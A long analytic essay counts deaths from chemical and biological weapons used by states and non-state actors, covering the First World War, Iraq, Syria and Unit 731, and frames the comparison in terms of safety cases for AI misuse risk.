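# Chemical and biological mass-casualty harm by states and non-state actors: the historical record and what it implies for AI risk

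## What counts as chemical or biological harm by a state or a non-state actor?

Chemical and biological weapons harm people by poisoning them or by giving them a disease. Governments have used them in war since 1915, when the German army released chlorine against Allied troops in Belgium, and some have also poisoned prisoners and dissidents. Cults, insurgents, terrorists and ordinary criminals have used them too. Two treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons.

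Comparing the harm that states and non-state actors have done with chemical and biological weapons requires first deciding which deaths to count. Counting the Nazi gas chambers as chemical killing adds millions of deaths to the state total. Treating the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India as sabotage would add several thousand to the non-state total, many times the number of deaths in a leading database of ideologically motivated attacks.

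The comparison also matters for AI risk. AI developers worry that a model could give an attacker uplift, meaning that using it makes the attacker more likely to cause harm or increases the amount of harm. To argue that a model is safe enough to release, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In a safety case about misuse, the developer may claim that the safeguards withstand a lone amateur or a small terrorist cell (covered attackers) and make no claim about a government laboratory (an excluded attacker). Even if governments caused most of the past deaths, excluding them leaves out most of the danger from AI only if they also account for most of the AI-added harm, which is expected harm with AI available minus expected harm without it. They may not, because a government that already employs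 the necessary chemists may gain little from a chatbot.

### Chemical agents, biological agents and toxins

A chemical agent is a toxic chemical that someone uses to kill, injure or incapacitate. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, defines a toxic chemical broadly in *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Whether a toxic chemical is a weapon depends on its purpose, so chlorine is legal when it is meant for treating water but is a chemical weapon when it is meant for gassing soldiers in a trench. A chemical can qualify even if it isn't on any of the treaty's lists.

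The OPCW sorts agents by what they do to the body. Choking agents such as chlorine and phosgene make the lungs fill with fluid. Blister agents such as sulfur mustard burn the skin, eyes and airways. Blood agents such as hydrogen cyanide stop cells from using oxygen. Nerve agents such as sarin and VX block an enzyme in the nervous system, causing seizures and paralysis at high doses. Riot control agents such as tear gas cause brief irritation and count as chemical weapons when used as a method of warfare. These differences matter when counting casualties because the agents kill at different rates; mustard, for example, injures many people but kills a small percentage of them.

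Some analysts use a narrower definition. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, separated terrorism with "materials", meaning any poison or pathogen, from terrorism with "weapons", meaning agents that a military had developed and selected for its own missions. By that test, the sarin that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 was a weapon, while the salmonella that another cult used to make 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984 was only a material. The distinction is useful for judging how capable an attacker was, but a count of harm needs the wider category because poisons and pathogens can injure or kill people whether or not a military developed them.

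A biological agent is a living organism or virus that someone uses to cause disease. Past weapons programs sought to use anthrax, plague, smallpox and tularemia, according to *Biological weapons*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Toxins are poisons that living organisms make, such as ricin from castor beans. They fall under both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but many sources classify them as biological, including the databases of START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports that 51 percent of the biological events in its main file on non-state attackers involved a toxin. Because "biological" in that file covers both germs and toxins, toxins need their own label.

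Only some biological agents can spread beyond the people the attacker exposes. A pathogen multiplies inside its host, and if the disease is contagious, the patient passes it to others through coughed droplets, blood or other fluids. A fact sheet from the National Academies (2004) gives smallpox and Ebola as examples. Inhaled anthrax also multiplies in the body, but the patient does not pass it on, and a toxin does not multiply. The fact sheet distinguishes "contagious" from "infectious", which describes how few particles it takes to make someone ill. Tularemia and Q fever are highly infectious but not contagious.

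Sarin, ricin or anthrax can harm only the people reached by the cloud, drink or letter carrying it, but smallpox can spread beyond the people first exposed because each infected person can infect others.

### States, non-state actors and insiders

A state actor is a government, its armed forces or its agencies, acting under official authority, and a non-state actor is a person or group acting without that authority. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, uses nearly the same definition. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* describes a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The term is broader than "terrorist" and also covers cults, criminals with a grudge or a debt, and insurgent groups, which take up arms against a government and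 often hold territory.

An attack by a state is a state act even if it is covert and has few victims. For example, the Bulgarian secret police killed the exiled writer Georgi Markov with a pellet of ricin in 1978, and Israel's Mossad tried to poison a Hamas leader in 1997. Zanders found that a 1995 survey of chemical and biological terrorism included operations by intelligence services, along with many cases that he thought were arguably homicide, suicide or extortion for money.

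Researchers have long counted insurgents as terrorists, which Binder calls counterproductive. At least 122 of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks in his main file, or 43 percent, took place amid an active insurgency. Insurgent groups often have more resources than terrorist groups and a more stable place to work. An organization that runs a town and a workshop may be more like a small state than like a man trying to make ricin at home, so anyone making an argument about what "non-state actors" can do needs to specify which kind they mean.

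An insider is an attacker who uses materials, skills or access gained through legitimate work, including work for a state. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, attribute the 2001 anthrax letters to an insider, Bruce Ivins, who worked at a US Army laboratory. No government authorized the letters, so they count as non-state harm, although a state had supplied the training and the access.

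### Five choices that any count must make

The death toll of an attack is usually more certain than the number of injured. For the Tokyo subway attack, Zanders gives 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, while Ackerman and Jacome give 12 dead and more than 1,000 injured. Binder counts at least 5,845 injured in all ideologically motivated attacks from 1990 to 2024, yet Zanders's injury figures for Tokyo and the same cult's earlier attack in Matsumoto already come to about 6,100. Binder and Zanders must define "injured" differently, perhaps because one includes people who went to a hospital frightened but unharmed. Deaths are the better main measure, but injuries should be reported beside them, since a count of deaths alone understates the harm from a weapon like mustard.

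The same choice affects the phrase "mass-casualty event", an event that kills or injures many people. The phrase is unclear unless the writer gives the threshold and says whether it includes the injured. One START database flags cases with as few as five casualties for closer attention, according to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024). Ackerman and Jacome reserve "weapon of mass destruction" for harm greater than that of all but the largest conventional attacks, and they find no unequivocal non-state case.

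A count must also either include accidents or cover only deliberate use. State programs have killed people accidentally, as in the 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union. Including such deaths measures the danger of having a program at all, rather than only what actors have deliberately done with these weapons. UNODA warns, however, that investigators would struggle to tell whether a suspicious outbreak was caused by nature, an accident, sabotage or warfare.

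What counts also depends on the setting. Some histories of chemical warfare cover only battlefields and bombed towns, leaving out gas chambers, experiments on captives and the poisoning of dissidents. This understates the harm done by states, which have had power over far more people than any cult or gang.

It is harder to decide whether to count delayed deaths. Blister agents often leave survivors with permanent lung damage, according to the OPCW, and some of those survivors die years later of an illness that no doctor connects to the gas. Counting them is fairer to the victims, but it replaces recorded deaths with estimates, and it mostly raises the state total because armies have exposed the most people. Whether herbicides count depends on intent. The OPCW would treat them as chemical weapons where someone used them deliberately to harm people or animals through chemical action, which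 differs from stripping leaves off a forest and making people ill in the process. Deaths from onward infection belong with the direct deaths, even though they may come weeks after the attack and far from it, because a contagious weapon works by spreading.

The last choice is whether to count alleged cases as well as known ones. Governments have reasons to accuse their enemies and to deny their own conduct, and UNODA notes that the 20th century saw false accusations of biological attack. The National Academies fact sheet gives a figure of more than 50,000 deaths from Japan's plague attacks in China but qualifies it with "allegedly", and the biological total depends heavily on whether that figure is included. Official claims also affect the non-state record. The Chinese government reported 22 events by one group in 1998, and these make up all but two of the Chinese events in Binder's 35-year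 file. It is sensible to keep a low count of well-attested deaths and show the disputed ones as a range above it.

### Three hard cases

Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about 2.7 million Jews at five killing centers in occupied Poland. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum puts the toll at about 1,000,000 at Auschwitz, 925,000 at Treblinka, 435,000 at Belzec, and at least 167,000 each at Sobibor and Chełmno. Most of the victims were gassed. According to the museum's *Gassing Operations*, the killers used carbon monoxide from engine exhaust at four of the centers and Zyklon B, a pesticide that gives off hydrogen cyanide, at Auschwitz.

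The 2.7 million figure is only a rough count of gas deaths. It includes some victims who were shot, as the US Holocaust Memorial Museum notes, and people who died at Auschwitz from causes other than gas. It omits the killing centers' non-Jewish victims and the hundreds of thousands of people whom mobile killing squads gassed in vans. It also omits the patients who died in the "euthanasia" program, which killed about 250,000 people with disabilities, some by gas and others by lethal injection.

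The gas chambers meet every element of the definition: a toxic chemical, a deliberate purpose and a state. They still need a separate line. Their victims were prisoners in sealed rooms, so wind, distance, gas masks and the other limits on chemical weapons in the field did not apply. The regime's control over its victims made the killing possible. It murdered more than three million other Jews outside the killing centers, many of them without gas, which suggests that it would have gone on killing if gas had not been available. The death toll is also so much larger than every other entry that the states' share of any total would reflect the Holocaust alone. Leaving it out would be worse, because that would hide the deadliest use of poison by any government. Totals should therefore appear both with and without it.

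The count excludes the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide chemical plant and killed several thousand people. Ackerman and Jacome list it as "possible sabotage" among the events that come closest to a non-state attack with a weapon of mass destruction, but they say that doubt remains about either the intentions or the casualties in each case they list. Nobody has established that anyone meant to harm the people of Bhopal, and without that purpose there was no chemical weapon. Binder counts 546 known deaths in all the attacks from 1990 to 2024, so proof of sabotage would make Bhopal by far the largest entry on the non-state side.

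In November 1978, more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple, an American cult, died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, nearly all of them from cyanide that their leader, Jim Jones, had ordered them to take. About a third were children, who were murdered, but how freely the adults drank is disputed. The case involved a toxic chemical, a deliberate purpose and a non-state actor, yet it does not fit most ideas of an attack well. START's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its Global Terrorism Database lists as one criterion an intention to coerce, intimidate or send a message to an audience beyond the immediate victims, which is hard to find in a cult that poisons its own members. The cult controlled its victims much as a state controls its prisoners, so for consistency Jonestown should be treated like the gas chambers and counted in a separate line, on the non-state side.

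### What the datasets leave out

Terrorism databases exclude state violence by design. The Global Terrorism Database includes only attacks by sub-national perpetrators, and Binder's files cover only non-state actors, including those who used radiological or nuclear material.

| Dataset | Years | What it holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database (START) | 1970–2020 | More than 200,000 incidents with any kind of weapon | State violence; plots that never reached an attempt; part of the insurgent record |
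| Main event file (Binder) | 1990–2024 | 593 plots and attacks, nearly all with a suspected ideological motive | State violence; purely criminal cases |
| Criminal event file (Binder) | Mainly 2014–2023 | 71 criminal plots and attacks | State violence; most earlier crimes |

Separating criminal cases from ideological ones leaves more harm out of the main file than it seems to. The criminal file is small, but it records 64 deaths and at least 3,180 injuries, more than half the number of injuries in the main file, which covers 35 years. A companion file on individual attackers, which goes back to 1932, includes twelve people whose plots each killed five or more. All twelve had criminal motives, and together they killed 203 people. The National Academies' 2024 report also mentions an estimate that purely criminal uses outnumber ideological ones.

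The figures have gaps even within their scope. Binder used only public sources and could not establish the number of deaths in 28 of the 284 attacks. He also gives 65 fatal attacks as 31.3 percent of the total, but 65 is 23 percent of 284, so one of the two numbers is wrong. The United States dominates the criminal cases, probably because its court records are easier to read than other countries'.

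For states, the numbers come from military medical records, trials, inquiries and historians' estimates, each with its own rules, so comparing states with non-state actors by number of events is worthless. The non-state files include failed attempts that hurt nobody, while the state record consists mostly of episodes large enough for historians to study. Deaths are easier to compare if the years match. Binder's 546 cover 35 years and the state record covers more than a century, so non-state deaths before 1990 have to come from individual case histories.

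## How many people have states killed with chemical weapons?

Since 1915, states have killed between 32,000 and 144,000 people with chemical weapons in war. This range excludes people killed in the Nazi gas chambers and survivors of chemical attacks who died of their injuries years later. The First World War accounts for more than half of both the low and high figures, and the records of Russian deaths, the largest part of that war's toll, are very weak. For most later campaigns, it is much easier to show that a government used gas than to say how many people the gas killed.

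### The First World War

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened cylinders holding about 150 tonnes of chlorine (Jones, *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*) and let the wind carry it over French and Algerian soldiers who had no masks. The death toll is uncertain even for this famous attack. Scientists for Global Responsibility gives a figure of 350, while other accounts give more than 1,000.

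The British replied with chlorine at Loos in September 1915. Germany introduced phosgene, another choking agent, that December and mustard in July 1917. Each of the main powers made its own agents, and *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* puts their combined output at more than 200,000 tons. According to *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, phosgene killed a larger share of its victims than chlorine did, partly because men who had breathed it often seemed well at first. Nearly all the victims of these agents were soldiers.

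Books and articles usually put deaths from gas in the First World War at about 91,000, out of 1.3 million casualties. The unrounded figure, 91,198, is the sum of a country-by-country table that Spartacus Educational's *Poison Gases in the First World War* reprints without a source. The table appears to come from *Chemicals in war* (Prentiss and Fisher, 1937), a treatise by two officers of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service. It probably built on an earlier study from the same service, *Comparative study of World War casualties from gas and other weapons* (Gilchrist, 1928).

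Other versions of the total are not independent estimates. In an exchange with Sparrow in the *New York Review of Books*, Van der Kloot put the dead at 90,198, of whom 62 percent were Russian. His total is exactly 1,000 lower than the usual one, and the table lists 1,000 deaths under "Others", so he almost certainly used the same table without its last row. He was correcting Sparrow, who had blamed mustard for all 90,000 deaths. This cannot be right because armies rarely if ever used mustard against the Russians. The same mistake appears in the medical literature, for example in *A review on delayed toxic effects of sulfur mustard in Iranian veterans*.

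The historian L. F. Haber, whose father Fritz had directed the attack at Ypres, had better access to the archives and arrived at a much lower figure. He counted 496,000 killed and wounded in the four countries whose data he thought dependable. *Gas Warfare* (1914-1918-online, 2016) reproduces his figures and warns that all such data are inaccurate.

| Country | Casualties, usual table | Deaths, usual table | Casualties, Haber |
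|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 475,340 | 56,000 | no figure |
| Germany | 200,000 | 9,000 | 107,000 |
| France | 190,000 | 8,000 | 130,000 |
| British Empire | 188,706 | 8,109 | 186,000 (United Kingdom) |
| Austria-Hungary | 100,000 | 3,000 | no figure |
| United States | 72,807 | 1,462 | 73,000 |
| Italy | 60,000 | 4,627 | no figure |
| Others | 10,000 | 1,000 | no figure |
| Total | 1,296,853 | 91,198 | 496,000 |

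The two sets of figures are close for Britain and the United States but far apart for Germany and France, where the usual table has suspiciously round numbers. The British death toll is also uncertain. Charles Foulkes, who commanded the British gas troops, put it at 6,109, which is 2,000 fewer than in the table, and admitted that his figure left out men who died after the war.

The Russian death toll is the bigger source of uncertainty. The table implies that 12 percent of Russian gas casualties died, compared with 4 percent for everyone else. The Russian rate may be higher because Russian soldiers got good masks late, but the figure may equally be a guess that later writers copied. According to 1914-1918-online's *War Losses (Russian Empire)* (2018), historians cannot settle even the total number of Russian war dead from the surviving sources, and the number who died of gas must be harder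 to establish.

Applying the usual table's death rates to Haber's lower casualty figures gives a cautious minimum of about 20,000 deaths in the four countries with dependable data. The true total must be higher, because this minimum excludes Russians, Italians and Austro-Hungarians, but any estimate of how much higher depends mostly on how far one trusts the 56,000 figure.

### Ethiopia, China and Yemen

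Between the world wars, several governments used gas against people who had no gas themselves, mostly in colonies and rebellious provinces. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning Course's *The History of Chemical Warfare* lists Soviet use against the Tambov uprising in 1921, Spanish and French use against Berber rebels in Morocco from 1921 to 1927, Italian use in Libya in 1928 and Soviet use in Xinjiang in 1934. There is no usable death count for any of these cases.

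Italy's invasion of Ethiopia was the largest of the colonial campaigns. From late 1935, Italian aircraft attacked Ethiopian troops with mustard gas and also hit villagers and livestock. The soldiers had almost no protection, and many fought barefoot. Red Cross doctors treated the burns. In June 1936, Emperor Haile Selassie told the League of Nations that there were tens of thousands of victims. Italy's defence ministry did not admit the gas attacks until 1996.

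There is therefore very good evidence of use but poor evidence of how many people died. Histories often cite 15,000 chemical casualties, a figure that combines the dead and wounded and is usually credited to a Soviet estimate. If they died at the overall rate of 7 percent in the usual First World War table, the toll was about 1,000. It was probably higher, because the victims had no masks and little medical care. Counting all 15,000 as dead gives an upper limit for that estimate, though the emperor's claim would exceed it.

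Japan used chemical weapons in China from 1937 until the end of the Second World War. Its army made them in Japan and issued irritant and vomiting agents widely, but kept the blister agents mustard and lewisite for fewer, more serious attacks. The victims were mainly Chinese soldiers, who seldom had masks, but civilians died too. According to Chinese accounts, Japanese troops put gas into tunnels under the village of Beitan in Hebei province in May 1942 and killed at least 800 people hiding there.

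China's wartime Nationalist government counted about 37,000 casualties from Japanese gas, of whom some 2,100 died. Later Chinese historians have argued for 80,000 or more casualties and about 10,000 deaths. The Nationalist figure came from army reports, so it would have missed most villagers, as well as soldiers whom the Japanese shot or bayoneted while they were helpless from gas. The later figure is more inclusive but was reconstructed decades afterwards. Japan's use of gas is not in serious dispute, because captured Japanese documents and munitions left behind in China confirm it.

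Egypt's use of gas in Yemen is less well documented. Egyptian forces intervened in the civil war to support the republicans, and between 1963 and 1967 their aircraft attacked royalist villages, apparently with phosgene and mustard. Nobody knows how much of the arsenal Egypt had made itself. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning Course mentions some 40 reported incidents, which it describes as allegations in its main text, but its timeline presents Egypt's use of chemical weapons as fact. Egypt denied using them. The best evidence comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose doctors examined victims in 1967 and concluded that poison gas had killed them. Two attacks that year, at Kitaf and Gahar, reportedly killed roughly 300 people, and estimates for the whole war go up to about 1,500.

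These totals leave out two other cases from the same decades. Rhodesia's white-minority government poisoned food, drink and clothing meant for guerrillas, but its victims are hard to count. American herbicide spraying in Vietnam is excluded because it targeted the forest.

### Iraq

Iraq began chemical weapons research in the 1970s and expanded it quickly after its 1980 invasion of Iran stalled. The work centred on a complex near Samarra that operated under the name of a pesticide company. Iraq produced mustard first, then the nerve agents tabun and sarin and, late in the war, some VX. It later told UN inspectors that it had made about 3,850 tonnes of agent and used more than 100,000 filled munitions in combat.

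Iraq could not have made its chemical weapons without foreign help. West German companies supplied equipment and helped to build the plants, and traders in several countries sold Iraq the starting chemicals. Much of this trade was legal at the time because the same goods could be used to make pesticides. In 1985, after UN experts had confirmed Iraqi gas attacks, some exporting countries formed the Australia Group to coordinate their export controls. Iraq then tried to make more of the ingredients itself but never stopped depending on imports. Few suppliers were prosecuted. One exception was the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat, whom a court in The Hague sentenced in 2005 to 15 years in prison for complicity in war crimes. Later appeals lengthened his sentence.

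Iraq first used chemical weapons against Iran in 1982 or possibly earlier, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning Course, and used them regularly from late 1983. This was the most extensive chemical warfare since 1918 and the first use of nerve agents in combat. UN specialists who visited Iran in March 1984 identified mustard and tabun, and in 1986 the Security Council named Iraq as the user. Most victims were Iranian soldiers and volunteers, but in June 1987 Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard on the Iranian town of Sardasht, killing more than 100 people and injuring thousands. Iran probably did not use chemical weapons, according to the course.

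Estimates of how many Iranians Iraq killed with chemical weapons range from about 5,000 to about 20,000. The higher figure appears, with a question mark, in a Scientists for Global Responsibility table that draws on Wikipedia. Figures around 5,000 appear in Iranian medical writing and refer to people who died soon after exposure. US intelligence published casualties battle by battle, including 8,000 to 10,000 at the Faw peninsula in February 1986, but did not say how many died. The lower figure fits better with the low death rate from mustard gas. But nerve agents kill faster, and Iraq relied on them more in the last offensives of 1988, for which casualty figures are sparsest.

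In 1987 the Iraqi government began using the same weapons against its own Kurdish population. On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked the town of Halabja with mustard and nerve agents, shortly after Iranian troops and allied Kurdish fighters had captured it. Most of the dead were civilians, many of them families sheltering from ordinary bombs. Human Rights Watch put the death toll at a minimum of 3,200, based on individual names, and the usual estimate is 5,000. Smaller gas attacks on Kurdish villages in 1987 and 1988 probably killed hundreds more. Tens of thousands of other Kurds died in the wider campaign, known as the Anfal, but Iraqi troops shot most of them, so those deaths don't belong in a chemical count.

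Responsibility for Halabja was disputed for some years. The US State Department suggested in 1988 that Iran had also used gas there, and some American analysts made the same argument. Survivors' accounts and Iraqi documents captured in the 1990s point to Iraq alone. An Iraqi court convicted Ali Hassan al-Majid, the commander responsible, of ordering the attack, and the government hanged him in 2010.

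None of these figures includes people who died long after exposure. Mustard can cause new illness as much as 40 years later, according to *A review on delayed toxic effects of sulfur mustard in Iranian veterans*. In 2003 Khateri and colleagues reported that, of 34,000 exposed Iranians, about 42 percent had lung damage, 39 percent eye damage and 25 percent skin damage well over a decade after the attacks. It is hard to say how many died from the effects of mustard, because some would have had lung disease anyway.

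Researchers usually estimate delayed deaths by comparing survivors with a group who were not exposed. *A 39 Year mortality study of survivors exposed to sulfur mustard agent* describes an early example from 1975, in which Norman compared 2,718 American veterans exposed to mustard in the First World War with 1,855 who had been in hospital with pneumonia and 2,578 with wounded limbs. Without such a comparison for Iran, any total is speculative. But if one in ten of the 34,000 survivors died early, those 3,400 delayed deaths would exceed the documented minimum for Halabja.

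After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council sent inspectors to find and destroy its remaining chemical and biological weapons. They supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, filled and empty, and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent. The biological program took much longer to find. Iraq denied until July 1995 that it had ever had an offensive program, although the inspectors had by then found that it had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could need. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan, and Iraq admitted much more.

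Iraq declared that before the 1991 war it had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin. It never used them, and said it destroyed them that summer. Inspectors could not fully verify this claim, but the US-led teams that searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no surviving biological weapons. Iraq's biological program therefore adds nothing to the death toll, although Iraq had placed the filled weapons within reach of its forces during the war.

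### Syria

Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, reports that a Russian general, Anatoly Kuntsevich, twice arranged for large quantities of sarin ingredients to reach the Syrian weapons agency between 1992 and 1994. During the civil war, Syria's government used sarin in a few attacks and chlorine in many more, mostly dropping the chlorine from helicopters.

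The deadliest attack hit Ghouta, a group of opposition-held suburbs of Damascus, on 21 August 2013. UN investigators confirmed that rockets had delivered sarin, but their mandate did not extend to naming the attacker and they gave no death toll. Others did, and their figures hardly agree:

- The US government said 1,429 people had died, including at least 426 children.
- The Syrian Network for Human Rights (2025), a monitoring group opposed to the Assad government, recorded 1,144 dead and about 5,935 injured. The dead were 1,119 civilians, 99 of them children, and 25 opposition fighters.
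- Médecins Sans Frontières reported 355 deaths among 3,600 patients at three hospitals that it supported.
- British intelligence said at least 350.
- French intelligence could confirm at least 281 deaths from videos, and thought that the toll might be as high as 1,500.

The three low figures are minimums from particular hospitals or videos, so they are consistent with a total above 1,000. The gap between 426 children and 99 is harder to explain, because it is too large to result from a few missed bodies. The Syrian Network's count is the better central figure because it comes from a running record of individual deaths, whereas the US government did not publish a list of victims with its estimate.

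The Syrian Network for Human Rights (2026) documented 222 chemical attacks in Syria between December 2012 and December 2024. It attributed five to Islamic State and 217 to the government, and counted 1,514 deaths in the government attacks. A statement carried by ReliefWeb divides the dead into 1,413 civilians, 94 opposition fighters and seven captured government soldiers. By the network's figures, three-quarters of them died at Ghouta, 91 at Khan Sheikhoun in 2017 and 43 at Douma in 2018. The remaining 236 or so died in more than 200 other attacks, an average of roughly one death per attack. Adding the 370 deaths outside Ghouta to the lowest and highest specific counts for Ghouta gives a range of about 650 to 1,800 deaths for the whole war.

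International investigators have formally attributed only a small part of these attacks. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes the latest case, an attack on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The organization's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on a cave system, injuring 35 people. It was the seventh incident the team had investigated. Fact-finding reports on sixteen other reported incidents were still pending.

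The fall of the Assad government in December 2024 has made more evidence available. The new authorities have handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents, but 19 of the 26 known problems with Syria's weapons declarations remained unresolved in March 2026, and inspectors may need to visit more than 100 sites. When inspectors reached a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, Syrian officials told them that the cylinders had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard a month earlier.

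### Ukraine and Sudan

Laboratories working for the OPCW have repeatedly confirmed CS, a type of tear gas, in samples from the battlefield in Ukraine. They found it in a grenade and in soil from a trench (OPCW, 2024), and then in further grenades and in soil and vegetation around them (OPCW, 2025). Ukraine's delegation to the OPCW cites a third confirmation in June 2025. None of these reports identifies who was responsible, because the teams had no mandate to establish where the grenades came from (Arms Control Association, *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*).

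*Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that an inquiry published in November 2026 found that a Russian drone dropped a CS grenade on Ukrainian soldiers in September 2024. Ukraine led the inquiry with technical help from the OPCW, so the attribution to Russia is Ukraine's, although the laboratory result is independent.

The wider claims remain allegations. Ukraine says there have been 14,000 such incidents since 2022 and that soldiers needed medical care in 3,000 of them. The US delegation to the OPCW (2025) accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. The OPCW's published findings do not confirm this. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them.

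Very few people appear to have died of the gas itself. In July 2025, the Dutch defence minister cited at least three deaths. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* cites Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use the gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them. A count of chemical deaths would leave those soldiers out, so it would understate the gas's contribution.

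The allegation against Sudan's army is of a more serious kind, but the evidence for it is weaker. In 2025 the US government determined that the army had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. The US repeated the finding at the OPCW in July 2026, as The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reports, and it has imposed two rounds of sanctions. Sudan denies the allegation and has set up its own committee to investigate.

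More evidence came out in September 2026. *The Washington Post* published documents and footage that suggested a program to make chlorine bombs. Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW investigator, told The National that the material was consistent with such a program but did not show whether the army had used the bombs. A separate team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses. Two of them described barrel-like objects falling from an aircraft at the Al-Jaili refinery in September 2024. About 20 workers then had trouble breathing, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026). The team found the accounts credible but could not identify the substance or conclude that it came from a weapon.

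The OPCW has not confirmed any use of chemical weapons in Sudan. Its Director-General, Fernando Arias, told member states in March 2026 that the secretariat had no authority to investigate on its own initiative, and in November his successor, Sabrina Dallafior, was still waiting for detailed information from the Sudanese government. No published source gives a credible number of deaths. The number may be small even if the allegations are true. In allAfrica's *Sudan's Military Is Accused of Using Chlorine Bombs*, the researcher Anneleen van der Meer points out that chlorine dropped from the air is so imprecise that it rarely kills.

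### Low and high estimates

The figures below cover deaths during or soon after the attacks. Several are rough, and the low figures for the First World War and Ethiopia are calculated from casualty numbers rather than body counts. The figure of 56,000 Russian deaths is doubtful, but it makes up almost two-fifths of the high total, slightly more than the high estimates for all the later campaigns combined.

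| Campaign | Main agents | Low | High | Quality of the death count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1915–1918 | Choking and blister | 20,000 | 91,000 | Fair for four countries, very poor for Russia |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–1939 | Blister | 1,000 | 15,000 | Very poor |
| Japan in China, 1937–1945 | Irritant, vomiting and blister | 2,000 | 10,000 | Poor |
| Egypt in Yemen, 1963–1967 | Choking and blister | 300 | 1,500 | Poor |
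| Iraq against Iran, 1982–1988 | Blister and nerve | 5,000 | 20,000 | Poor |
| Iraq against the Kurds, mainly Halabja, 1987–1988 | Blister and nerve | 3,200 | 5,000 | Fair |
| Syria, 2012–2024 | Nerve and choking | 650 | 1,800 | Good outside Ghouta, disputed within it |
| Russia in Ukraine, since 2022 (alleged deaths) | Riot control; choking alleged | 0 | 3 | Allegation only |
| Sudan, 2024–2025 (alleged use) | Choking | No count | No count | None |
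| Total, rounded | | 32,000 | 144,000 | |

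## How many people did Japan's biological warfare kill?

The Japanese army infected Chinese soldiers and villagers with plague and cholera, in addition to gassing them. The surviving evidence supports an estimate that Japan's biological warfare killed between about 4,000 and 40,000 people, although some writers put the toll at several hundred thousand. The estimates differ partly because they combine different kinds of deaths. Some victims were prisoners who died in experiments, and others died in attacks on Chinese cities that investigators later studied closely. The largest estimates depend on counting deaths from epidemics that may or may not have begun with an attack.

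### Unit 731 and the Ishii network

Most of the work took place in Unit 731, a secret unit of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force that occupied Manchuria in northeastern China. An army doctor, Ishii Shiro, founded it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of biological weapons in war but left states free to develop them. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army’s Biological Warfare Program*, repeats a story that the ban convinced Ishii that Japan needed such weapons. After two years of visiting American and European research facilities, Ishii persuaded the army to open a laboratory at its medical school in Tokyo in 1932. Reformers wanted to shrink the school, and Tsuneishi's last lecture, *731部隊？なぜ今？* (2024) ("Unit 731? Why Now?"), suggests that its heads agreed to the laboratory because they hoped a medical weapon would save the school.

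Ishii's men began experimenting on captives in the autumn of 1933 at Beiyinhe, a village about 100 kilometres south of Harbin. About ten doctors worked there, all under false names. In 1936 the army made the unit official as an epidemic prevention department, later renamed to include water supply, and built it a large complex at Pingfan, just outside Harbin. By then the researchers were no longer mainly army doctors. Kyoto Imperial University sent a first group of eight in 1938, and more civilians followed.

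As the war spread, the army set up sister units in Beijing, Nanjing, Guangzhou and, in 1942, Singapore. Historians call the whole organization the Ishii network. At the end of 1939 it had a staff of 10,045, of whom 4,898 worked in Tokyo or at Pingfan, according to Tsuneishi. A separate body, Unit 100, worked mainly on diseases of animals and crops.

Ishii did not act on his own. Tsuneishi's lecture quotes the diary of Endo Saburo, a Kwantung Army staff officer who in November 1933 inspected another army site, where experimenters used poison gas, cyanide injections and electric shocks on captives. In a document from the previous month, the War Ministry had asked the Kwantung Army to assist the visiting researchers. The prisoners' deaths should therefore be counted as deaths caused by the state.

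### Prisoners killed in experiments

Historians know of no prisoner who survived Unit 731, and the Japanese army burned almost all its records of the experiments as the war ended (Johnson, 2021, *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731's Human Experimentation*). Estimates of the number killed therefore depend on a few documents that reached the Americans and on what members of the unit later said.

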